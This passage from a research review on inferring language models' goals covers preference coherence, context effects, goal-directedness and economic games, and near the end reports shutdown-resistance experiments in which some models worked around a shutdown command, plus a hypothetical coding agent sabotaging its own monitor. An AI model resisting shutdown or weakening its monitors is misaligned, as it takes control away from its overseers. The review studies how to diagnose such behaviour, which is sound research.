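| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
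| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet has perfect transitivity and the worst possible label score. This can happen because Buchanan and Foster remove the effect of position before they measure transitivity. They show each menu in both orders and take half the difference between the two log-odds of answering "A". Suppose the log-odds are 3 when the safe portfolio is A and 1 when it is B. The model then answers "A" 95% of the time in the first order and 73% in the second, so it usually picks whichever option comes first. Its corrected preference for the safe portfolio is (3 − 1)/2, or 1. A model's corrected preferences can therefore be perfectly transitive even if position decides most of its actual answers.

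Buchanan and Foster find that position affects choices only between identical or nearly identical portfolios. They see no economic harm in the bias when the portfolios are identical, because the client gets the same portfolio either way. The bias does more harm to someone inferring goals, because it distorts close choices, which are the best evidence of how strong a preference is.

Adding a third, worse portfolio also distorts how strongly a model prefers one of the other two. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 is what would result if the third portfolio changed the odds between the others by a factor of about 15. Even so, a stable objective underlies the choices. No model preferred a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk. After correcting for position, a simple formula that trades return against risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the log-odds of the models with public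 weights. It fitted the Claude models noticeably less well, although the measure of fit for proprietary models is not directly comparable.

### When the model is writing something

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) write in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that the utilities Mazeika and colleagues found persisted through translation into seven languages, changes in phrasing and capitalization, and the addition of unrelated text. Because none of these changes gives the model a different task, Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and with no task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing.

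In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. Llama 3.3 70B's decisions differed significantly between two contexts in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in only 10% of comparisons, and changing how randomly the model picks its words did so in 5%. A model's choices can therefore be fairly stable when a question is paraphrased and still change with the task.

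The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths prevented in seven regions of the world, and the prevention of the AI's own shutdown. The overall order hardly changed between contexts: the average correlation between two contexts' rankings was 0.96, where 1 means identical. Yet 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. These results are compatible because the average move was only 2.5 places and each outcome was compared across ten pairs of contexts.

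The *exchange rates*, the ratios between utilities, changed more. Suppose that "no change" has a utility of 0 and that preventing a death has a utility of 3 in two contexts, while a million dollars has a utility of 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Preventing the death has the higher utility in both contexts, but it is worth 1.5 times as much as the money in the first and 3 times as much in the second. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the largest exchange rate in the five contexts by the smallest.

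| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Largest exchange rate ÷ smallest (median pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

The average of the last column, 2.47, overstates the typical instability because the ratio compares the two most extreme of five noisy estimates. The usual change between two contexts was a factor of about 1.55. Ratios also become unstable when the outcome in the denominator has a utility close to zero, which probably explains why a few pairs changed by a factor of 38 or more.

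Some of the changes concern choices that safety researchers care about. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the preferences themselves changed or only the model's prediction of what the user wanted. A copywriter with settled opinions would also write different things for a newspaper and for a video blogger, and the video script requires the model to speak as the user. So models may still have stable preferences of their own, but the results undermine the assumption that a bare question reveals them. The bare question was the second most unusual of the five contexts, after the Reddit post, and it pushed all five models towards favouring richer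 countries.

The smallest model's choices changed least with context and Claude Sonnet 4.6's changed most, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models rank options more consistently. Both trends could be real, since a more capable model may be better at adapting its choices to the job. But five models are too few to establish the trend in context-sensitivity, and a small model's noisier choices would make its changes harder to detect.

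### Dollar values that do not add up

The strength of a preference can also depend on how somebody asks about it. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt described a traveller's or tenant's preferences in words. Some questions asked for the most this person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. Others named two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

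A model's answers to related questions should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $500 for flight X, which costs $350, and up to $400 for flight Y, which costs $220. The user would gain $150 from X and $180 from Y, so the price of Y could rise by $30 before the two were equally good. If the model answers $80 when asked directly how much the price of Y could rise, no single set of values is compatible with all its answers.

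Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. The direct answer differed from the calculated one by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. In one to six of those comparisons, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers. They also looked for the set of dollar values that best fit all of a model's answers. The remaining error was 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

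Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant inconsistencies but the largest error on hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which would make any discrepancy harder to distinguish from noise. Counting only significant inconsistencies can therefore make an erratic model look more coherent than it is.

These questions are about what a described user wants, so the inconsistency could lie in the models' estimates of another person's preferences rather than in preferences of their own. The study also has no human comparison, and people's statements about what they would pay are known to depend on framing. For goal inference, the result is mainly a reason not to take the numbers a model puts on preferences at face value.

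Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different properties. Mazeika and colleagues, and Buchanan and Foster, found that rankings are transitive once the effect of order is averaged out. Trhlik and colleagues found much the same overall ranking in every context. The details of the ranking are less stable, as is how much more the model values one thing than another. The findings disagree on this last point. Mazeika and colleagues treat these exchange rates as properties of a model, while the later results suggest that they also depend on the context.

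### Do longer tasks make models less coherent?

Choosing between two options takes one step. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied coherence in longer reasoning and action. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. Their method divides a model's average error into two parts:

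error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. The researchers call variance divided by error the *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a coding agent attempts a task many times and its program passes a certain test 70% of the time. With a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.3. The bias is 1 − 0.7, so its square is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 0.7. For a single test of this kind, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. An agent that passes nine times in ten therefore scores as more incoherent (0.9) than one that passes once in ten (0.1), although most people would say that the first pursues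 the task more consistently. This happens because error-incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from variance, not the size of the error.

Hägele and colleagues used this squared-error version for coding and a version based on Kullback–Leibler divergence for multiple-choice questions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. In every model, errors were more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning or more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so they compared different attempts at the same question. Longer-than-average attempts were still considerably more incoherent, though accuracy differed little.

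This comparison shows that question difficulty can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused. When the researchers instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance.

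Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. That may describe the failures correctly, but variance in a system's errors does not show that the system has no goal, since a Boltzmann-rational agent has a goal and still errs at random. Likewise, the larger networks in the imitation experiment had learned the objective better but still could not follow it steadily. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but did not give the model a goal it had lacked.

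Bias is not a reliable sign of a goal either. A model that always picks the second answer to a multiple-choice question, whatever that answer is, makes the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. The measure counts this failure as systematic, even though it comes from a habit rather than a goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias can be defined only relative to a target chosen by the researchers, and that their tasks did not involve badly specified training objectives. Where the objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore better evidence of how reliably models do what they were asked than of what other goals they might have.

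### Can't or won't?

If a model does badly at a long task, an observer needs to know whether it lacked the ability or did not use it. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, described earlier, cannot tell these apart, because a clumsy agent that tries hard and a skilled one that hardly tries may behave alike. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that takes ability into account:

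goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

The simplest task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model had three to five blocks to choose from and could measure each as often as it liked, but every measurement had an error of around 10%. To find out how well the model could do, the researchers gave it a separate test in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made estimation errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's average 17 cm and the model's average 16 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that estimates heights badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as the simulated builder's.

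Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1, which represents full goal-directedness, on at least one task. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built poor towers from the measurements it had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, close to full goal-directedness. The models kept roughly the same order across four kinds of task, so the measure seems to capture a fairly general trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not nearly to the level of its ability.

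The developers have since replaced all of these models, and the researchers left out models trained to reason at length because those models often invented the environment's replies. The scores therefore don't show how goal-directed newer systems are. The method is still useful as long as the model understands how the parts of the task fit together and uses its full ability on the short tests. If it underperforms on those tests too, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness.

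Calling the shortfall unwillingness also goes a little beyond the evidence. A model that measures carefully when that is its only task might lose track of the need to measure when it also has to plan a tower, and Everitt and colleagues could rule out only the length of the text as a cause. Alternatively, the model might be pursuing another goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model with the goals of building a tall tower and giving a short answer would have reason to stop measuring early. The score measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a model that pursues a competing goal is scored as less goal-directed.

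### Which kind does most harm to goal inference?

Random variation is the least serious problem for inferring a model's goals, because an observer can make up for it with more data. She needs about 22 times as many choices to reach a given confidence if the model picks its favourite option 60% of the time than if it does so 90% of the time, but she can run the model as often as she likes. Cycles in the model's preferences would be more serious, but they appear to be rare in the larger models.

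Order and wording can mislead an observer more, but she can check for both by swapping the options and rephrasing the question. Uneven effort over a long task is harder to correct for. If a model measures each block only once, an inverse planner that assumes the model does its best would take this as evidence that the model cares little about the tower. Tests of the separate skills can at least show that the model was capable of more.

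Dependence on context is probably the worst of the four. Within one context the choices may be transitive, stable under rewording and easy to predict, so every check the observer makes there will support her conclusion. She cannot average over all contexts as she can over two orders, because there is no complete list of contexts. It also isn't clear that a change of context is irrelevant in the way a change of order is. Someone who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 only with bare questions would have found that it ranked preventing a death above preventing AI self-modification for every region of the world. Repeating the test would not have shown what it would choose in a school essay.

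## What has goal inference found in language models?

Preferences inferred from simple questions may not predict what a model does when other players and later rounds matter. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* tests this by inferring preferences separately from one-off choices and from play in games where several motives conflict.

### A player with five weaknesses

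The paper's *Preference-Behavior Model* uses one equation for what a player wants and another for how it acts. If a game ends with X tokens for the player, Y for its partner and a score of E for the environment, the player values that outcome at

U = [ w_m × ((1 − κ)X + κY) − w_q × |X − Y| + w_e × E ] / 10

The weights w_m, w_q and w_e measure how much the player cares about money, inequality and the environment. A player that likes inequality has a negative w_q. The absolute values of the three weights must add up to 1, because doubling all the weights and halving the player's precision would leave the predicted choices unchanged. κ is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's tokens, so it is 0 for a selfish player and 0.5 for one that values both players' tokens equally.

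The probability of action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [ (1 − ω) × P_full(a) + ω × P_one(a) ] + ε/11

P_full describes a player that looks ahead to the end of the game, and P_one describes a player that looks only at the current round. Both make the probability of a proportional to exp(β × Q(a) + b × repeat(a)), where Q(a) is the value of the action and repeat(a) is 1 if the player did the same thing in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The five behavioural parameters are:

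- Precision, β, which works as it does in the ordinary Boltzmann rule.
- Discounting, δ, which multiplies the value of later rounds.
- One-step planning, ω, the probability that the player ignores later rounds altogether.
- Repetition, b, which multiplies the odds of repeating the last action by exp(b).
- Lapses, ε, the probability that the player picks one of the 11 possible actions at random.

Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 of a token to the player and 0.8 to its partner, and the partner copies the player's last contribution. For each extra token it contributes, the player loses 0.4 now and gains 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player that plans ahead should contribute in every round except the last, provided the discount factor δ is above 0.5. A selfish player that looks only at the current round never contributes. An observer who assumed perfect planning would see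 this second player turn down a profit and have to look for a motive other than money.

Selfishness, discounting and short-sightedness can all lower contributions, so the observer infers the preferences and the behavioural parameters together by Bayes' rule. Her priors favour good planning, so she infers a weakness only if the choices are hard to explain without one. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and the researchers accept that their method doesn't establish a unique division between preferences and errors. They also model only one habit, repetition, so their method would have to treat any other habit as a preference or as noise.

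### Three games and 24 instructions

Each game lasts one to five rounds. In every round, the player and its partner each receive ten tokens and pick a number from 0 to 10. The partner is a script whose rule is in the prompt.

- In the *public goods game*, the number is a contribution. It costs the contributor something but usually earns the two players more in total, and it helps or harms the environment depending on the scenario.
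- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, the players may lose part of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold. The environment then suffers too.
- In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, the number is the effort a player puts into extracting a shared resource. Too much effort lowers the return for both players and can make the resource collapse.

The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. In a control condition, they gave the models no instructions about what to value. In 24 others, they described a persona whose priorities combined concern for money (the player's own, the partner's or both), a liking or dislike of inequality, and concern for the environment. One persona cared only about the environment, and another cared about none of these things. Under every condition, each model played 500 scenarios of each game, including 100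 that it played ten times to show how much its choices varied.

The same models also answered 15 sets of one-off questions, most of them from experimental economics. In some, the model decided how to divide tokens with a passive recipient. In others, it chose between keeping tokens and spending them on an environmental cause, for instance by retiring EU emission permits.

### Questions and games imply different preferences

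In the control condition, the one-off choices implied that all three models gave about equal weight to their own tokens and the other person's, but their play in every game implied that they gave almost no weight to their partner's. The inferred concern for the environment was also much lower in the games, and close to zero for all three models in the common-pool game. The inferred concern about inequality was low in both settings.

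In the last round of the public goods game, no copying partner can reward the player, so contributing a token is worthwhile only if κ is above one third. A player with κ at 0.5 should contribute all ten tokens, and one with κ at 0 should contribute none. The researchers compared the two settings in last rounds because planning ahead makes no difference there. In all three games, the models still earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted, so trouble with planning several rounds ahead can't be the whole explanation.

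The result for the partner's tokens is fairly strong, because both settings measure the same thing. The environmental result is weaker, because in the questions tokens go to a stated cause, while in the games the environment is an abstract score. A model could reasonably care about emission permits but not about a score. Each game also had only one description. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task can alter a model's choices, so a different story about the same payoffs might have produced more generous play.

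### Recovering goals that the researchers assigned

When a model is given a persona, the observer can compare the inferred weights with the instructions. The correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game, compared with 0.83 for the one-off questions. The table averages the estimates across the three models.

| Preference | Instructed value | Inferred from games | Inferred from questions |
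|---|---|---|---|
| Share for the partner (κ) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Share for the partner (κ) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The games recover extreme goals well but barely distinguish a money weight of one third from one half. The correlations are high partly because many of the instructed values are extreme. The method is therefore better at identifying which things a player cares about than at measuring how it trades them off.

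The estimates also depend on the game. The persona that cares only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1. Its average estimate was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in that game. The low estimate may also arise because restraint in the common-pool game can both protect the resource and raise a player's own earnings, so choices there may be weaker evidence of the player's motive. If they provided no evidence, the estimate would fall back on the prior, whose median is 0.29.

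A mistaken belief could have the same effect. The observer assumes that the player understands how the resource regrows and what its partner will do. If a player whose goal is to protect the resource misjudges how much extraction is safe, the observer may underestimate how much that player values the environment.

### Do the inferred preferences predict new choices?

The researchers fitted their model to three quarters of the scenarios and used it to predict choices in the rest. It predicted them more accurately than a perfect planner with the instructed preferences. It also did better than a version that kept those preferences and fitted only the behavioural parameters, and this second improvement was statistically significant in every game. The language models therefore departed from their instructions in a pattern that carried over to new scenarios and that the five kinds of planning error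 did not explain.

The evidence for the behavioural parameters is less clear. When the researchers fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning, with β at 10,000, predictions got worse on most measures. A β that high gives suboptimal choices almost zero probability, so almost any allowance for error would improve the predictions. The researchers did not test the most natural alternative, an ordinary Boltzmann rule with fitted preferences and a fitted β, so it is unclear how much discounting, short-sightedness and repetition add to that rule.

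The preferences and behavioural parameters fitted to one game also predicted play in another without adjustment. In most cases, they predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a perfect planner given the persona's instructions. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's play in the common-pool game, and of Muse's play in the public goods game from its common-pool play. Fitting to the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions of play in the other two games, possibly because that game shares features with both.

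So an observer who has watched a model play one game can predict its play in another about as well as someone who has read its instructions. This is useful when the instructions are secret, but it doesn't confirm that she has separated goals from errors correctly, because she carried the preferences and the behavioural parameters over to the new game together. If she had mistaken some of the model's short-sightedness for selfishness, her predictions could still be accurate.

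### What a persona can validate

With personas, the observer knows the player's assigned goal in advance, which is rare. Recovering that goal shows that the games contain enough information to tell broad goals apart, and that the method doesn't confuse, say, concern for a partner with concern for the environment. But when the estimate differs from the instruction, the observer can't tell whether she misread the player or the player failed to follow the instruction.

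The test provides much less evidence about inferring goals that nobody instructed. The instructions mention the same things that the utility equation measures, so the observer's hypotheses always include the right answer, but they might not include a model's own goal. For example, a model without a persona might try to answer as a sensible economist would. The equation has no term for this goal, but the observer would still infer weights for money, inequality and the environment.

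An instructed goal may also work differently from one that a model acquired in training. The model can read the persona's priorities in the prompt before each move, whereas training may have left it with only a tendency to share when a question looks like a test of fairness. The finding that the models play selfishly without a persona therefore cannot be checked against a known goal, and it depends more heavily on the assumed equations.

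### Honest or kind?

A model that reviews someone's work may have to choose between telling the truth and sparing their feelings. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues infer how models weigh these aims, using equations that Yoon and colleagues developed in 2020 for human speakers.

In a typical test, somebody has baked a cake that the speaker would give one to five stars. The language model chooses the speaker's reply from eight options, four adjectives and their negations. The assumed speaker chooses a remark u with probability proportional to exp(β × U(u)), where

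U(u) = w_inf × ln P(listener infers the true rating) + w_soc × (average rating the listener infers) + w_pre × ln P(listener infers φ)

The first term rewards informing the listener, the second rewards pleasing her, and the third concerns how the speaker comes across. The parameter φ is the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty).

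This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the third term. The cake deserves one star. If the listener hears "terrible", they give one star a probability of 0.8 and expect 1.2 stars on average. For "not amazing" the figures are 0.4 and 2.1, and for "good" they are 0.02 and 4. The table shows what each remark is worth to three speakers.

| Remark | Mostly honest (w_inf 0.8, w_soc 0.2) | Even (0.5, 0.5) | Mostly kind (0.2, 0.8) |
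|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Not amazing | −0.31 | 0.59 | 1.50 |
| Good | −2.33 | 0.04 | 2.42 |

Each speaker prefers a different remark, so an observer can infer the weights from the remarks. People who try to be both honest and kind do tend to describe bad work with indirect phrases like "not amazing".

Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all since superseded. When prompts told the models to be informative or to make the listener feel good, the weights moved in the expected direction, and further than people's weights do under the same instructions. Versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on kindness. The researchers also followed smaller open models through training on human or synthetic feedback. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model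 seemed to matter more than the feedback data or training method.

The instructed shifts are the best evidence that the weights are meaningful, for the same reason as with the personas above. The check on new data is weaker evidence because it shows only that the fitted weights did better than randomly chosen ones, with an average squared error of 0.03 compared with 0.06.

The equation assumes that the speaker plans elaborately, considering what the listener will conclude about both the cake and her motives. Murthy and colleagues reduced one source of error by asking each model separately whether a phrase such as "not amazing" fitted each rating, so they didn't have to assume that it understood the words as people do. But if a model has only learned "not amazing" as a stock reply to bad cakes, the observer will wrongly infer that it wants to seem both honest and kind. The equation also assumes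 that every extra star pleases the listener equally. If a model treats the step from one star to two as the most important, the fitted weights will be wrong even though it does care about the listener's feelings.

### Reconstructing the reward from training

When developers train a model to increase a known reward, researchers can compare that reward with the one inferred by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) used IRL to reconstruct the rewards used to train language models. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) argues that such methods treat all examples as equally informative, and proposes concentrating on the hard ones.

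They first trained small models to produce less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. For each of 20,000 prompts, they then collected one completion from the model before this training and one from the model after it. They assumed that the later completion was the preferred one and looked for a reward function R that agreed. In one version, the probability of preferring the later completion is

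P = exp(Δ/τ) / (exp(Δ/τ) + 1)

Here Δ is R(later) minus R(earlier), and τ sets the amount of random error. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with 1/τ in place of β. A *failure* is a pair that R ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The new method gives failures extra weight and requires a clearer difference between the two completions.

The table compares three ways of fitting R for a model with 410 million parameters. The first score is the chance that R ranks a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one. The second is the distance between R and the true reward after removing differences of scale. This distance ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for exact opposites.

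| Method | Separates toxic from non-toxic text | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures, found with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures, found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels came closest to the true reward, but by their figures it was further away than ordinary IRL. It sorted texts best, and its reward was useful in practice. When they trained another model on a reward recovered by their method, 6% of that model's output was toxic, compared with about 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the true reward.

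They also prove that stricter demands on failures leave fewer reward functions to choose from, and present this as a remedy for unidentifiability. This helps only if the correct reward function remains among them. If the trained model was nearly indifferent between two completions, demanding a clear difference rules out the correct function. That could explain why the version without labels sorted texts so well but ended up further from the correct reward function. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may treat real ambiguity as error.

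The planner in this method is the training process, and the method assumes that every change made by training was an improvement. If training also happened to make replies shorter, the reward inferred by IRL could favour short replies. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only what the developers rewarded. A model that had merely learned to avoid swear words might produce nearly the same pairs as one that avoided all insults. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, and the models had a single training objective, so the results are more a test of the method than a finding about current systems.

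### Are language models fair and patient?

Economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford applied structural estimation, their field's version of inverse planning, to ten open models (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026, *What Do LLMs Want?*). Each model divided a pot of money with another player. If the other player refused the offer, the model kept everything, so a selfish player should offer nothing. Most of the models often offered close to half.

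The researchers explain an offer of a share p by the value

v(p) = (1 − p) − g × max(1 − 2p, 0) − e × max(2p − 1, 0)

where g measures dislike of keeping more than half and e measures dislike of keeping less. The model chooses p with probability proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), which is again the Boltzmann rule. For the models that tended to share, g came out between about 1.5 and 3.7, while estimates for people are around 0.4 to 0.5 on both scales. The researchers conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

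The evidence supports the direction of that conclusion better than its size. When two players divide a fixed pot, every dollar the model keeps beyond half also increases inequality, so it's impossible to tell from its choices how much it values money and how much it dislikes inequality. For Phi 4, a Microsoft model, the estimates were g = 1.48, e = 1.82 and λ = 0.31. Setting g to 0.71, e to 0 and λ to 0.07 gives each offer practically the same probability as those estimates do. The equal offers establish only that g is above 0.5, which is still higher than the human estimates. The games in the Preference-Behavior Model avoid this problem by varying how much a player's sacrifice is worth to its partner.

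The inference also depends on what the model believes about the game. The equation assumes that the player isn't worried about refusal, but Phi 4's justification for one offer was that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". Acceptance matters in a better-known game, where refusal leaves both players with nothing. If the model was treating the problem as that game, an even offer could be a selfish player's attempt to avoid refusal. Offers also varied greatly with framing. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% when it advised the player, but offered about 44% when told to take the player's role. When the researchers presented the same problem as a currency trade, offers moved towards zero.

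A second task measured patience. On each simulated day, an unemployed worker receives a wage offer and can accept it for life or collect a benefit and wait. Suppose offers are $100 or $200 with equal probability and the benefit is $50. A worker who plans correctly accepts $100 if her daily discount factor is below 0.5 and waits for $200 if it is above. If a model plans correctly, its discount factor can be inferred from the lowest wage it accepts.

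The average discount factors fell mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. At a daily factor of 0.5, $100 a week from now is worth only 78 cents today, far less than it would be worth to a person. Cook and colleagues suggest that training models to answer users quickly may make the models impatient.

A failure to plan is at least as plausible. Many of the models' thresholds fitted no discount factor, often because the model accepted wages below the benefit, which impatience cannot justify. Phi 4 Reasoning had a clear threshold in 758 of the analyzed cases, and a discount factor could explain only 324 of them. The prompts also gave a daily chance of dying, and a worker who plans ahead should accept a lower wage when that chance is higher. In seven of eight models, the chance of dying had no significant effect on the threshold, although the average wage had a large one. The risks may have been too small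 to matter, but the same result would appear if the models simply accepted any wage close to the average. In that case, the discount factor would describe a rule of thumb and would not predict how long the same model would wait for anything else.

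## Which tests separate a goal from a habit, a role or a misunderstanding?

An impatient worker who plans ahead can accept the same job offers as one who takes any wage close to the average, so an observer may not be able to tell them apart by watching how they respond to more offers of the same kind. She could instead spread the offers more widely while keeping the average wage the same. The worker who plans ahead should then usually hold out for a higher wage, because the best offers have improved and he can still refuse the worst, while the one who only wants something near the average has no reason to change.

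A useful test changes the situation so that the rival accounts predict different behaviour. Reversing the order of the coding and writing tasks was one such test. Suppose two accounts give a model's usual behaviour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85. Seeing that behaviour once more shifts the odds between them by about 6%. If the accounts give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 to what the model does after some change, a single trial can shift the odds by a factor of eight.

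Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Propensity Inference* that changes in a model's behaviour are more informative than the raw rate at which it misbehaves. Suppose a newly trained model hardly ever interferes with its own shutdown. It may care less about surviving, or it may have become reluctant to tamper with any procedure that people set up. In the second case, it might still protect itself from a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. An observer can separate the two explanations by comparing how often the model interferes when this would save it and when it would make no difference.

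### Four changes and what they predict

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that has put a bug in the program that monitors it. The bug looks like sabotage, but it could also come from confusion or a mistake, and each cause needs a different remedy.

The agent may have the goal of escaping scrutiny. It may instead have a habit of writing that particular bug, which was common in the code it learned from. It may be playing the role of a rogue AI because something in the prompt suggested such a story. Or it may have misunderstood its instructions and thought the check it disabled was out of date. The table shows what each of these accounts predicts after four changes.

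| Change | Goal | Habit | Role | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route: an automatic filter rejects that bug | Weakens the monitor in another way | Writes the same bug again or gives up | Finds another way if the story calls for it | Tries again to remove the "outdated" check |
| Alter the incentive: the program now monitors a different system | No bug | Same bug | No bug if the story was about escape | Same bug |
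| Clarify the instruction: every check is current and must stay | Bug remains, perhaps better hidden | Same bug | Bug remains | No bug |
| Change the role or context: remove whatever suggested the story | Bug remains | Same bug | No bug | Same bug |

No single row separates all four accounts. Clarifying the instruction tests for a misunderstanding but doesn't distinguish between a goal, a habit and a role. Altering the incentive separates a goal from a habit, and only the last row clearly separates a goal from a role. The predictions are also less firm than the table suggests, because a model may drop a weak goal when given a clear instruction, or stay in a role after one of its cues is gone. The table also omits any account that nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to begin an investigation by generating hypotheses, as *Model Incrimination* does in its study of six environments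 where models behave suspiciously.

The comparison can also mislead if researchers start from a scenario they picked for its high rate of misbehaviour. Suppose they write 100 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace a model, and run each version 20 times. The model has a 5% chance of misbehaving in each run, whatever the wording. About four times in five, at least one version will show misbehaviour in 4 or more of its 20 runs. If the researchers pick that version and rerun it without the threat, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues call this *circular analysis*. To avoid favouring any one condition when they adjusted their own scenarios to produce more misbehaviour, they tried each adjustment on random combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models.

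### The shutdown experiments

Researchers have argued most about shutdown resistance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of Palisade Research, asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a message that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

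All four accounts can explain this. The model's goal might be to survive, or it might be to finish the problems. The model might instead have a habit, learned in training, of working around whatever stops a program from running. Or it might have mistaken the message for part of the puzzle.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined these possibilities with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They ran each version of the set-up 1,000 times.

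| What the model knew | Complied with the shutdown |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

These rates can't be compared with Palisade's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a model as non-compliant unless it ran the command immediately. A model that looked through some files and then let the shutdown happen failed by their standard but passed by Palisade's.

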